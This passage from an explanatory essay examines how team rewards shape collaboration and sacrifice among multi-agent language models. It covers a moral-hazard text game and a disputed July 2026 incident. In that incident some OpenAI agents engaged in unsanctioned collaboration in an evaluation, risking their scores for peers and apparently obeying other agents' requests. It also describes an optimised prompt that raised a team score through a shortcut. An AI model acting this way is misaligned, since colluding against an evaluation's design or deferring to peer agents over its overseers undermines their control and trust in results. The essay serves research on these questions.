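Chen and colleagues then tested the models on seven collaboration tasks that were not used in training, such as puzzles in which different agents hold different clues. All three models improved on all seven tasks. They also shared more of their private information and ignored their teammates' contributions less often.

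For comparison, the researchers trained the same models in the same environment with a reward based only on the final team outcome. These models still saw examples of how to make a useful request, so they did not learn purely from the outcome. Their total score across the seven tasks was lower than that of the models trained with information rewards. The feedback a team reward gives therefore affects how well models learn to collaborate, even when both rewards favour collaboration.

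The results are evidence of a skill that transfers, but they do not show an altruistic motive, because a model that shares more in a new puzzle may have learned only that sharing is how such puzzles get solved. They also do not show that the agents are willing to make sacrifices, since the agents in these tasks have a common goal and telling a teammate about a clue requires only the effort of writing it down.

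### When one agent pays and the team benefits

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026), who also worked on the task with the shared key, studied what happens when helping does require a sacrifice from the helper. Malenfant built a text game around what economists call moral hazard in teams, in which an agent bears the whole burden of an effort that others cannot easily observe but receives only part of the benefit.

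Each agent in the game has to choose between several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Another agent can find out which one it is and post a warning, but has to pay a fee, k, and give up a sure local reward of 0.35. In one version for two agents, a script controlled the partner so that the team succeeded if and only if the model paid for the information. Success was worth 1 in total, and the model's share of it was α. Helping therefore changed the model's own payoff by

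α − 0.35 − k

With a fee of 0.10, the model gains by helping only if its share is above 0.45. Helping is worth 0.55 to the pair whatever the share, so a model that received the pair's total payoff would always gain by helping at this fee.

These payoffs appeared in the instructions, and none of the models had been trained on them as a collective reward, so the experiment tests how models respond to a described incentive. Malenfant collected 3,015 decisions from each model.

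OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the formula closely. It never helped when it would lose 0.05 by helping, and always helped when it would gain 0.05. An observer who saw only the second case might call the model altruistic, even though it didn't help when its share of the reward was less than what it gave up by helping.

Two models from Anthropic behaved differently. Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. Both models correctly answered every question about which choice had the higher payoff, so they were not misreading the payoffs. In their written reasoning, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and said that keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice mattered more. Malenfant considers this consistent with a policy that puts safety first.

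This is stronger evidence than helping under a pooled reward, because models pursuing the stated payoff would be expected to refuse. The behavior still has several possible explanations. A model may care about the other agent, follow a general rule about preventing harm, or have learned in training that warning people is the right response to a hazard.

Some results do not fit a stable concern for the other agent. Opus 4.8 helped in only 14.8% of decisions where the loss was 0.05, well below its average of 46.3% over all decisions with a loss, so it must have helped more often when it stood to lose more.

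Fable 5 also changed its behaviour when models controlled both agents and played the whole game, paying for the information in 55.6% of cases when there was no fee and in 5.6% when the fee was 0.15. A researcher who had run only one of these experiments could have described the model as selfless or as unwilling to pay for others, depending on which one they ran.

Malenfant also used an automatic method to raise the team's overall score by rewriting a model's instructions. For Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of cases in which the model paid to find out about the hazard fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

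The model had found a shortcut. The unsafe option in the original game always looked the most valuable, so an agent could avoid it without a warning. When Malenfant changed this pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one version and to zero in another. Training on a collective score reinforces whatever raises the score, so it will reinforce helping only as long as there is no easier way to succeed.

### The disputed case of July 2026

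In August 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported that some OpenAI agents had risked their own scores in an evaluation that July to help their peers. Each agent was supposed to work separately on its own task. An agent that cared only about its score in that evaluation had no obvious reason to risk it for another agent. Most proposed explanations therefore look to how OpenAI had trained the agents.

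One hypothesis is that the agents had trained on a summed reward, which can make it worthwhile for an agent to give up its own answer, as in the earlier example of five agents. They would then have kept doing this in an evaluation that scored each agent separately.

The hypothesis requires that each agent had its own answer to submit during training, since otherwise it had no score to give up, and that the reward combined the agents' scores.

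Another explanation is the training of subagents, which handle parts of a task for a coordinating agent, the orchestrator. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, writes that OpenAI believes this training was important in teaching agents to defer to other agents. A subagent trained to do what the orchestrator needs may learn to put aside its own work when another agent asks for something. Anderson adds that this is the only kind of multi-agent training that appears in public information.

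The agents may also simply have followed their peers' instructions. During training, doing what a message asks is often a reliable way to earn a reward, so an agent could learn to do it without considering who sent the message or whether the group will benefit. This explanation overlaps with the one about subagents, but it doesn't require the agent to have adopted the group's goals.

Both explanations are compatible with a shared reward. If every subagent is trained on the orchestrator's outcome score, they share a team reward, even though they have no scores of their own to add up. The summed-reward hypothesis differs from the others in its claim that agents had already learned during training to sacrifice their own score to raise their teammates'.

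The explanations predict different patterns of sacrifice. An agent that learned from a summed reward should weigh the group's gain against its own loss, so it should sometimes help without being asked and refuse requests that are not worth the loss. An agent that follows instructions should respond mainly to requests and pressure, even when the benefit to the group is small.

The investigators saw signs of both. Agents often pressed one another to accept a risk, and some volunteered. More than one mechanism may have contributed, and some of the sacrifices may have been small, since an agent that expected to fail its own task had little score to lose. Concern for the peers also remains possible. Distinguishing it from the other explanations would require controlled tests like those described for agent A, and knowledge of the agents' training rewards.

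In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives a more general explanation. It believes that the agents' unsanctioned collaboration began as a generalisation from multi-agent training, in which collaborating is beneficial. Later training reinforced it.

This explanation is compatible with a summed reward but does not require one. Agents that exchange information can each do better on their own tasks, so even individual rewards could reinforce collaboration. It is harder to see how individual rewards alone would teach an agent to risk its score for a peer, unless the agent expected something in return.

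In explaining where the collaboration came from, OpenAI describes models that launch subagents, delegate work to them and exchange information with them, but doesn't say whether a subagent's training reward was the team's result, a share of it or a score of its own. So the summed reward remains a hypothesis about OpenAI's training. The sacrifices alone can't confirm it, because other kinds of training could have produced them.

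Avalon-M1-Mini provides a partial check because its developers have stated how they shared its reward. If training on a pooled reward generally made agents more willing to sacrifice themselves elsewhere, one might expect to see this in the underwater game. Agents were already making sacrifices there at step 50, and the share who left when chosen by lot was not significantly higher at step 200. But Avalon-M1-Mini is a smaller model with a different training history, so this result cannot rule out the summed-reward hypothesis for OpenAI's agents.
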